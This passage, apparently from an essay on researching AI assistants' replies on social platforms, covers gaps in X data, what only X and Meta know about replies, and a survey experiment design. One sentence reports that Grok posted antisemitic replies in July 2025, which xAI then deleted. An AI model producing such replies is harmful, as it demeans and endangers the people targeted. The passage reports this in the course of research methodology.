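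Gaps in data from X would matter for a study of AI replies, because Grok's worst answers are the most likely to be deleted. After Grok posted antisemitic replies in July 2025, xAI deleted posts before outsiders could count them. Researchers who want a complete record have to collect replies as they appear.

### What only the platforms have

X and Meta know which users had a given reply on their screens, where it appeared, and for how long. They know why the assistant left a request unanswered, which version of the model replied, and what instructions it had at the time. They keep records of randomized tests that outsiders never hear about, and they can start a new one at any time.

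To learn what its users believe, a platform would have to ask them, as Twitter did in its surveys about notes, and link the answers to its record of what each person had seen. It could ask a day after somebody opened a thread and again a month later. A random group of users who saw no AI replies would serve as the comparison. The cheaper version of the experiment needs 392 people per group who answer both times.
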